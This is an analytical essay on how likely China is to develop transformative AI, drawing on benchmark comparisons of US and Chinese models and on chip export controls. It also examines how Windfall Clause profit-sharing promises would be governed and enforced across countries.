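# China as the second most likely developer of transformative AI, and who would receive the gains

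## What an AI windfall would be, and why the developer's country matters

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave this definition in a 2016 essay, and Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* adopts it for a series of posts on how lawyers might write a binding promise to share AI profits. The definition depends on an AI's effects rather than its skill, so a model that outscored every human expert would still fall short if farms, offices and hospitals carried on much as before. Growth figures do not yet show such a change. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* projects that the world economy will grow 2.6% in real terms in 2026 at market exchange rates, slightly less than the 2.9% of 2025.

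Experts who discuss where transformative AI might come from usually put the United States first and China second. The country matters for the distribution of wealth as well as power. A developer (the firm or public body that builds the AI system) has owners, pays tax somewhere and falls under some country's courts. If its profits were extreme, those facts would help determine who got richer.

### How large a windfall would be

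Windfall profits are one firm's yearly profits when they are large enough to be a noticeable share of world output. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) uses an indicative threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, and counts profit before income tax. The World Bank puts GWP for 2025 at $118.35 trillion (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product for World*), so the threshold for that year was about $1.18 trillion. The threshold rises as the world economy grows. In April, the IMF projected GWP of $126.3 trillion for 2026. Its October forecast, reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), was above $128 trillion, which would put the threshold at nearly $1.3 trillion.

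No firm's profits have come near 1% of gross world product (GWP). In 2018 the world's most profitable company was Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil producer. It was the only one that O'Keefe and colleagues could place above 0.1% of GWP, which was $87 billion of that year's $87.2 trillion. Apple came second with about $52 billion, or 0.06%, and a firm with that share would have to grow it about seventeenfold to reach 1%. These figures are eight years old and predate the present AI boom, so they are only a guide to the order of magnitude.

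Attaching obligations to the threshold also requires deciding in advance how to measure world output. The figures above convert national output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, the IMF puts world output in 2025 at $210.3 trillion, and 1% of that is $2.1 trillion. A firm that earned $1.5 trillion would be well over the threshold at market exchange rates but well under it at purchasing power parity. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract name a body, such as the World Bank, whose estimate would be used.

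Transformative AI would produce a windfall only if one firm could hold on to the gains instead of losing them to rivals and customers through lower prices. O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why a firm might: AI services cost little to supply to one more customer, large firms can pool data across many fields, and automation shifts income from wages to the owners of capital. They also say it might not, because if the skills a model learns in one field transfer badly to the next, the result could be many monopolies, each confined to its own industry. They add that economists are far from agreeing on the question.

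The best-known plan for the case where one firm does hold on to the gains is the Windfall Clause, a binding promise, made in advance, by which an AI firm gives away part of any windfall profits for the common good. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a short paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed it, and the longer report followed a year later. The firm would owe nothing at ordinary profit levels and a rising share above them, on a schedule called the windfall function. A separate body, the distributor, would receive the money and spend it. The whole thing is voluntary. Its inventors count that as an advantage over tax reform, since they need to convince individual firms and not political majorities, but it is also the weak point, and they concede as much: the closer a firm comes to a windfall, the more the promise costs it and the less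 likely it is to sign. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, describe the clause as a middle way between philanthropy and taxation. (Two of the five, Garfinkel and Dafoe, also worked on the original proposal, so this is a restatement and not an outside verdict.)

### Five questions about any developer

The developer's country matters mostly because the default ways to share a firm's windfall are national. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a tax on the windfall would overwhelmingly benefit the citizens of the country that levies it, and that this country would probably be wealthy already. Other countries would need their own way to tax or otherwise capture the gains, and many would not find one. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in a remark that Seger and colleagues quote that if most of the value goes to a handful of companies on the American West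 Coast, "that is a failure." The same objection would apply if those companies were in Beijing and Hangzhou.

The sums are large enough for governments to care about them out of self-interest. Voronoi puts 2026 output at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China. A profit of $1.28 trillion would equal about 4% of American output or 6% of Chinese output.

Where the money would go in a particular case depends on the answers to five questions:

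1. Who owns the developer's shares?
2. Which state taxes the profit?
3. Does company law let the directors promise part of it away?
4. Which law and which courts could enforce the promise?
5. Can a state stop the money or the technology from leaving?

Ownership matters because whatever remains after tax and gifts belongs to the shareholders, and share ownership is already very concentrated. Shareholders may live outside the country where the firm is based. Some developers may have no shareholders at all. Bridge counts non-profits and government bodies among possible developers, and for those the question is who controls the budget.

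A state's taxes and a developer's charitable promise would draw on the same money, because windfall profits are counted before income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot displace tax law. They would even let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but not a tax that only served one country's citizens. They admit that it would be hard to spell out the difference in a contract in advance.

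How freely directors can give away a company's money depends on where the company is incorporated, because the company law of that country or state governs its directors and shareholders. Bridge examines seven jurisdictions and notes that all of them require directors to act in what they believe in good faith to be the company's interest. Other rules differ. India requires companies above a certain size to give at least 2% of profits to charity, and English law requires shareholder approval for political donations. So a promise that one company's board could make on its own might require a shareholder vote elsewhere, or expose the directors to a lawsuit.

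Enforcement depends on the governing law, which the parties to a contract choose. In England and Wales a contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something in return, while Scots law has no such requirement. American courts can enforce a promise made without consideration if the other party has relied on it to its detriment. The English version of that doctrine can help a defendant but gives nobody grounds to sue. A charity that had given nothing in return for the promise might therefore win in New York and lose in London on identical facts. Bridge treats this as fairly simple to fix, since the charity can give the firm something small in exchange, such as one dollar.

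A commenter on Bridge's post raised a problem that looks more serious. If a court found a breach but based damages on what the promise was worth on the day of signing, when a windfall seemed remote, the firm would profit most by breaking its word and paying the damages. Bridge replied that English courts award damages for losses that both parties had in mind when they contracted, which should include the windfall, but that he would still prefer an order compelling the firm to pay what it had promised.

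A contract binds only its parties, so a government that never signed can still forbid the export of a technology, restrict payments abroad, block the sale of a company or take the company over. O'Keefe and colleagues think that a firm committed to global profit-sharing would be harder to nationalise, because other countries would object, though they grant that signing might also make the firm a target. Foreign objections seem a weak protection, since a government might well put up with them for 4% or 6% of national output a year.

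### Three places that need not coincide

"The developer's country" can refer to several countries. For example, an invented firm called Larkfield is registered in Singapore. Its engineers and data centre are in Canada, where it trains its model, and it sells most of its services to customers in Japan. Its promise to give away windfall profits is a contract with a charity in Kenya, governed by English law, with disputes to be heard in the English courts.

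Suppose the windfall arrives and Larkfield refuses to pay. The charity sues in London, where English law determines whether the promise is binding. A shareholder who thinks the directors should not have signed it relies on Singapore company law. Singapore, Canada and Japan may each claim tax on part of the profit. The Canadian government, which is not a party to the contract, can still stop the model from leaving the country. Even if the charity wins, Larkfield's assets are in Singapore and Canada, so the charity will need the courts there to enforce the English judgment.

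The firm's place of incorporation determines which law applies to its directors, and the contract is subject to its own governing law. Where the firm builds or sells its model matters most for physical control and for part of the tax. The parties can choose the governing law freely or almost freely, and founders have some choice over where to incorporate. A large data centre and several thousand engineers are much harder to move once a government takes an interest in where they are.

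Bridge chose jurisdictions with these differences in mind. Some were places where developers might build transformative AI, some were places where developers might have their legal home, and some had laws that international agreements often use. The list was England, India, Israel, Canada, Singapore, Ireland and the British Virgin Islands, which Bridge included as a centre of finance and business. China was not on it. Bridge trained in the common law, which descends from England, and left countries with other legal traditions to other lawyers. Bridge shelved the project in 2023. The phrase "a Chinese developer" is ambiguous in the same way as Larkfield's nationality. It can mean a firm whose staff and machines are in China, one whose parent company is incorporated in China, or one that Chinese investors own, and a firm may meet one of these descriptions without the others.

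### A rank is not a probability

To call China the second most likely developer of transformative AI is to give its place in an order, and an order leaves out the distances. Suppose that somebody will develop it, and that the United States has a 50% chance of being first, China 45% and the rest of the world 5%. China is second. Suppose instead that the United States has 90%, China 5%, and a dozen other countries share what remains. China is second again. (The numbers are invented. Anyone who doubts that transformative AI will arrive at all should scale them down.)

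The best strategy depends a good deal on how likely China is to develop transformative AI first. Suppose every American developer signs a Windfall Clause and no developer elsewhere does. If China's chance is 45%, there is a 50% chance that the winner hasn't signed, and a campaigner who has never looked at Chinese law has neglected most of that risk. If China's chance is 5%, the chance that the winner hasn't signed is only 10%, and someone with a small budget could reasonably spend nearly all of it on American firms.

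A 5% chance of a Chinese developer earning profits right at the 2025 threshold would be worth about $59 billion a year in expectation, more than Apple's 2018 profit on the estimate above. This is somewhat too high, since a country can develop transformative AI without any one of its firms earning a windfall. Still, a few months of a Chinese company lawyer's time would cost very little by comparison, so the low probability justifies doing less work on China but hardly justifies doing none.

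Country ranks also mislead when the promise in question binds firms. Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of developing transformative AI, split equally among five developers, while China has a 45% chance, with 30 of those points belonging to one developer. China is still the second most likely country, but the most likely developer in the world is Chinese, and its commitment would be three times as likely to matter as that of any American developer. A country's rank can also stay the same while its odds change. China could go from 5% to 45% and remain second throughout. Judging which of these cases is closer to the truth requires knowing how far Chinese models trail American ones and whether the gap is closing.

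## The view that China is second, and the measurements behind it

When O'Keefe and colleagues asked whether company law would let directors promise to give away part of a windfall, they examined only American law, mainly Delaware's, and Chinese law. They explained the choice of China in one sentence, saying that it "houses a substantial number of important AI firms." In endnotes, they referred readers to Jeffrey Ding's work for more and added that Cayman Islands law might also matter, since Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are incorporated there. Neither the sentence nor the endnotes rank countries. The choice is good evidence that people who thought about AI windfalls in 2020 already saw China as the other country to plan for, but it is hardly any evidence of how likely China is to develop transformative AI.

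In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, compared the two countries on investment, regulation, talent, computing power, model performance and how widely firms and people use AI. It found that China did not clearly lead in any of these. Its analysts expected China's industry to be "a close second to the US globally", with models three to six months behind and catching up. They thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States for good by 2030, the deadline the Chinese government set in 2017 for making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation.

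By the autumn of 2026 the ranking had become a premise in arguments about policy. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that if American firms slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead". China is the only rival he names in the passage. Amodei is not a disinterested judge, because Anthropic competes with those projects, but people with different interests make the same assumption.

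None of these judgments includes a probability that China comes first, though Recorded Future's "unlikely" comes closest. The judgments rely heavily on the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models, which several organisations have tried to measure.

### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

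Points on the index have no natural meaning, but the frontier's rate of growth can be used to convert them into time. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out, so one point equals a little less than a month. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, scored 144.6, a gap of 7.4 points, or about six months.

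Neither model was its country's best, though. On the same scores, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points, or seven and a half months. The scores are also too uncertain to measure the gap to the week. Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a width of 13.4 points, or nearly a year of frontier progress.

Another way to measure the lag is to count the months from each record-setting American model until a Chinese model scored at least as high. The table shows these counts, using Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026.

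| American record | Released | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 8 |
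| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 |

The average wait is about six and a half months, close to Epoch's figure. The longest wait in the table is nine months, so Epoch's maximum of 14 months presumably dates from the time of GPT-4. The last rows show slightly shorter waits than the middle ones, but the table can only include records that a Chinese model has already matched. GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March 2026 with a score of 158.6, which no Chinese model had reached six months later.

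Four Chinese developers appear in the right-hand half: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). They have taken turns as the closest pursuer, so a setback at one of them would not much affect the country's position.

The gap also varies within a single year because each country releases its best models on its own schedule. On 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the United States led by 10.7 points, or about nine months at the usual rate. On 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, the lead was 5.2 points, or a little over four months. Careful measurements made in April and July could therefore give very different results.

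### The American government's tests

Epoch relies mostly on public tests, which developers can prepare for. The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. The center tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In November, CAISI (2025) found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model up to then, though still behind the leading American models.

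The figure of eight months comes from the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each field equal weight. To turn the results into one number per model it borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. Every model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, every task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

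$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task has an even chance. CAISI then looked for the abilities and difficulties that fit all the results best. By this reckoning DeepSeek V4 was about as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek had published a more flattering comparison. On the tests it chose to report, V4 was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only two months old. CAISI says it committed to its own tests before seeing any results, and two of them are not public. The detailed scores show where the six-month difference between the two estimates comes from. On three mathematics competition sets, V4 solved 96% or 97% of the problems, and GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, solved 96% to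 100%. Scores this close to perfect can't show how far apart the models are. On other tests the gap was wide. V4 scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in a different programming language. It scored 46% against 79% on a partly private set of abstract puzzles, and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own, and an agency with a mandate to defend American leadership may prefer some results to others. On V4 Pro, however, Epoch AI agrees with CAISI almost exactly, scoring the model at 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150.0. The eight-month gap was a fair figure for DeepSeek but somewhat too long for China, because DeepSeek no longer had the best Chinese model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored 151.0 on Epoch's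 index, and GLM-5.1, released a couple of weeks before Kimi, scored about the same.

The next evaluation found a shorter lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model, released in June, about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. On cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had again rated its own model more favorably, placing GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

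### Why 2.7% and eight months can both be true

The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the leading American model 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one and called the gap "effectively closed". Most of the apparent contradiction with CAISI disappears on close examination of that percentage.

The 2.7% is a difference of 39 points between Elo ratings of about 1,464. Elo ratings come from chess. Here the contestants are models, and a person who sees two answers votes for the better one. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher, the formula predicts that it wins a share of

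$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the votes. For $d = 39$ that is about 56%. Voters would prefer the American answer 56 times in 100 and the Chinese answer 44 times, so the lead is real but small.

The percentage gap is meaningless because Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it from 2.7% to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%, without changing any prediction.

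CAISI's scores follow the same arithmetic, in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and on them GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 460 points. A task on which V4 has an even chance is one that GPT-5.5 solves about 93% of the time. So the comparison is 39 points against 460, measured on different things. A vote records which answer somebody liked. Most questions that people ask a chatbot are probably within reach of both models, and then the vote turns on tone and layout. CAISI's tasks have right answers, and many are hard enough that one model fails. For somebody who is choosing an office assistant the 39 points may well be the better guide. For a question about transformative AI the 460 points seem more relevant, since a system that reshaped the economy would have to do a great deal that present models can't. (Recorded Future worked out its three to six months from public Elo ratings, among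 other things, which may be why its estimate is at the low end.)

Percentage gaps from different indexes can't be compared directly either. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, gives the gap as around 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 3.2% behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July, which was equivalent to four or five months. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gave scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into its own index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which puts the Chinese model 28% behind. Because these are percentages of different arbitrary scales, they don't show that the gap grew ninefold in a few weeks. The only way to compare them is to convert them into months or odds.

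### Whether China has already caught up

The best evidence for parity is Kimi K3. Moonshot released it in July 2026, and within hours it topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, which collects votes of the kind just described. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says the model "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged the US by six to eight months.

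On Artificial Analysis's ranking, K3 was only weeks behind the leading models. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and below only Claude Fable 5, which was five weeks old at the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one week old.

K3 did worse than the best American models on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports cyberattack tests that the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran within a week of the model's release. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The models also had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any code on the victim's machine. The best American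 models achieved this for 20 of 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. The institutes call the results preliminary, and hacking is only one skill, but a gap this large would be surprising if K3 had caught up.

Epoch's estimate, built from many tests, falls in between, at four to five months. In points, that was the smallest lead the United States had held all year. By late November the gap looked typical again. Ahmed cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the upper end of his own range is nine months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which had no motive to play down Chinese models because it wanted Congress to take them seriously, described their performance as "near-frontier". On this evidence, Fedasiuk was right that a Chinese firm could get within weeks of the Americans on everyday work, but wrong that the countries had drawn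 level.

Observers also disagree about the trend. The Decoder read CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap and contrasted it with the chart from Artificial Analysis, where the gap had stayed about the same. The UK's AI Security Institute saw the gap narrowing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute put the best Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's chart ended before the release of GLM-5.2 and K3, which would have improved China's position on it. The waits in the table above vary between four and nine months, with at most a mild decline. All of this fits a roughly constant gap, with strong Chinese releases in summer 2026, better than a rapidly closing or rapidly widening one.

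### Advantages outside the benchmarks

Many people expect China to win even though the measurements put it months behind year after year. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, tried to explain why in the newsletter ChinaTalk. On a trip to Washington, she asked people who wanted a larger American lead how large it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that the worry has less to do with capabilities than with psychology. In her view, people suspect that China has some advantage the benchmarks miss, and they collect examples that confirm their suspicion.

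She sorts the supposed advantages into six. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and the others are selling AI, getting others to use open-weight models, and spreading AI through the economy. On talent, she cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still worked at one in 2025. Salaries at Chinese labs are about an eighth of American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and spare power is little help to a developer who can't buy enough advanced chips.

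Her point about data depends on how developers train models. They first train a model on an enormous mass of text (pre-training) and then refine it on chosen problems and examples (post-training). Although China watches its citizens closely, labs in both countries pre-train mostly on the same Western internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web and the big Chinese platforms block one another's data-collection programs. Pre-training also matters less than it did. She quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%.

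Qian argues persuasively that people mistake plans for achievements and resources for capabilities, but some of her numbers support her case less clearly than she suggests. The 100 researchers had all left China already, so they aren't evidence of how good the people who stayed are, and DeepSeek built R1 largely without returnees from abroad. The small staff isn't clearly a weakness either, because a company with a twentieth of Anthropic's people that stays within eight months of the frontier is either remarkably productive or getting outside help, possibly by copying from American models.

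The argument's time frame matters more. Qian asks how much these advantages would help China overtake the US during a deliberate American slowdown lasting months or perhaps a couple of years, and she answers "not much" for both talent and electricity. Over fifteen years, however, a country could build chip factories to go with its power stations. People who expect transformative AI soon should therefore find her more convincing than people who expect it in the 2040s.

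Other critics accept that America leads but deny that this settles anything. They argue that China cares more about getting AI into factories, shops and government offices than about building the most capable system, so ranking it in a race to transformative AI misunderstands its aims. Recorded Future partly agrees. Its analysts thought the spread of AI, rather than its invention, would very likely decide which country profited more. They could not say which country was ahead, though Chinese firms and institutions led in AI patents in many industries. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models had already spread widely through the American economy, and blamed a deliberate strategy by Beijing.

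The goal of wide use does not rule out the goal of leading in AI development. In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government called for world-leading theory and technology as well as applications. Recorded Future also considered it almost certain that Beijing, like Washington, sees leadership in the race to human-level AI as a matter of national security. AI counts as transformative because of its effects, which are slight until people use it, so a country with the second-best models and the fastest adoption could, in principle, see the transformation first. People who hold this dissenting view should therefore rate China's chances higher rather than drop it from the ranking.

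### The distance to third place

Ranking China second requires comparing it with other countries as well as with the United States. CAISI's charts cover only American and Chinese models, but Epoch AI also scores models from other countries. Its highest score for a developer based wholly outside the United States and China is 142.5, for Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral AI released in April 2026.

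An American model had passed that score 16 months earlier and a Chinese one nine months earlier. In late April the best American model scored 161.7, the best Chinese model 151.0 and the best French model 142.5. China was 10.7 points behind the United States and 8.5 points ahead of France. That is a good margin over third place, but it also puts China about as close to France as to the United States, contrary to what talk of a two-country race suggests. The comparison rests on one index and one French company, Mistral. If Mistral fell behind, no other French firm in Epoch's data could take its place, whereas China has other developers that could.

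China hasn't held second place for long. By Epoch's scores, the French company Mistral passed the best Chinese model with Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and stayed ahead until DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. Mistral retook second place that July with Mistral Large 2, then lost it in September to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and Epoch may not have scored every Chinese model of the time. Even so, O'Keefe and colleagues picked China as second about four years before this measure clearly put it there. Either they had foresight or they relied on something other than model quality, such as the number and size of Chinese technology firms.

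Britain's rank depends on how Google DeepMind is counted. Epoch AI lists the company under both the United States and the United Kingdom because it has an American parent and its head office in London. If its models were credited to Britain, Britain would have ranked first in the world in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out, and China would be third. For a windfall, it makes more sense to count Google DeepMind as American, because its profits go to Alphabet, and Alphabet's shareholders and the American tax authorities would have the first claims on them. But Britain could still assert some control over staff and computers on its own soil, which a ranking by nationality doesn't show.

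### From a lag to a probability

All of these measurements date a model from its release, but developers choose how long to wait between finishing a model and releasing it. If an American firm tests its model for four months before release, a Chinese firm tests for one, and the Chinese model comes out six months after the American one, then the Chinese firm finished nine months later. If the testing times were reversed, the gap would be three months. A developer that reached transformative AI might also keep it for its own use, and an index of released models would not record it.

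China's lag is also weak evidence of how well its developers would do in the lead. They know from American models which methods worked, and some of them train on those models' answers. The measured gap would look the same whether they could make similar progress alone or depend on American work to keep up. Recorded Future says a new algorithm could shift the contest towards either country before 2030. If transformative AI needs a new idea, the current ranking is less useful for predicting who will have it.

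The leader could also pull far ahead in capability even if the follower's lag in months stayed the same. At the present rate of progress, seven months correspond to about eight points on Epoch's index. If AI systems took over enough of the research to double that rate, the same seven months would mean a gap of 16 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5, which scored 150, and the best models a year later.

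A simple calculation shows how loosely the lag and the odds are connected. Assume that transformative AI arrives in China seven months after it arrives in the United States, give or take some error, and that the error follows a bell curve. If its standard deviation is three and a half months, China comes first about 2% of the time. If it is seven months, the figure is 16%. At 14 months it is 31%, and at 28 months it is 40%. The expected lag is the same in every case. (The bell curve is an assumption made for convenience, and so is the premise that the lag in released models carries over to transformative AI.)

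Epoch's record suggests that China has a small chance of developing transformative AI first, since its models have lagged American ones by at least four months since 2023. But the record covers a short period in which both countries built similar models by similar methods. Someone who expects that pattern to continue until transformative AI arrives in two or three years should put China's chance at a few percent, or perhaps 15%. Someone who expects transformative AI to take decades, or to need a new idea, has good grounds for 30% or more. The estimate also depends on whether Chinese developers can get the chips to keep up their present pace.

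## What limits China's catching up: chips, rented computing and distillation

China has plenty of engineers and power stations, but its developers still train their best models mostly on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Qian, who doubts most of China's supposed advantages in AI, thinks the supply of advanced chips and memory now limits China's compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Chinese developers have made up part of the shortage by renting chips abroad and by training on the answers of American models. In the autumn of 2026, the American government and American developers acted against both practices.

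### Three uses for the same chips

Developers use compute to train new models, run experiments and serve customers. Pre-training a flagship model occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, so a developer with too few chips must build a smaller model or wait longer for a large one. Before that, researchers test ideas on a small scale to learn which ones are worth a full run. A lab that can run fewer experiments will probably find fewer improvements, and Qian adds that it will have more trouble hiring, because researchers want to be free to test their ideas. Serving customers uses compute for every answer, but it also earns revenue.

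Customers noticed the shortage of computing power early. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the model ran so slowly that users complained, and the company acknowledged the problem within days. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* cites a report that DeepSeek held back a model to avoid the same problem. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that meeting customers' demands took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI and other American companies could devote massive amounts of compute to next-generation research. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*, which reported his remarks, also cites an estimate by the bank UBS that China's leading internet companies made about $57 billion in capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth as much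 as their American peers.

A small loss of chips can cause a much larger proportional cut in research. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and uses 70 to serve customers and 30 for training and experiments. If it loses a quarter of its supply and keeps all its customers, it has 5 units left for research, a cut of five-sixths. It could turn customers away instead, but it would lose revenue that might have paid for the next model. Real developers have a little more room, because many serve customers on Chinese chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, but this also means that losing Nvidia chips mainly reduces training.

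### What Nvidia may sell, and what has arrived

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for the H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best, and for similar chips from other makers. Officials now judge each application to export these chips separately, instead of presuming that they will refuse it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: a maker's sales to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers for use in the United States, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyers must screen their own customers. Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the Trump administration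 never agreed.

Few H200s have reached China's data centres. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

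The Chinese government had its own reasons to keep the H200s out, since it wants companies to buy domestic chips. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even if all $2.4 billion of that quarter's China sales came from those chips, they would have sold for $4,000 each, and an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either the count is too high, or many of the chips reached Hong Kong without being recorded in those sales. The real number matters because the Chinese government could release the stockpile whenever the shortage began to hurt.

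### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American export rules restricted where chips could go but put few limits on who could use them remotely. A Chinese company could lease a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore from a non-Chinese owner and train its model there on chips that Nvidia could not legally have sent to China. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were doing this, and that DeepSeek, which had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, was the exception. The Biden administration had written a rule to close this gap, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

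The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that renting provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. The United States is now trying to shut both channels, which by this estimate supply nearly half of the country's AI compute. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, which cites the estimate, also reports that Nvidia has begun to track the location of its chips to make smuggling harder.

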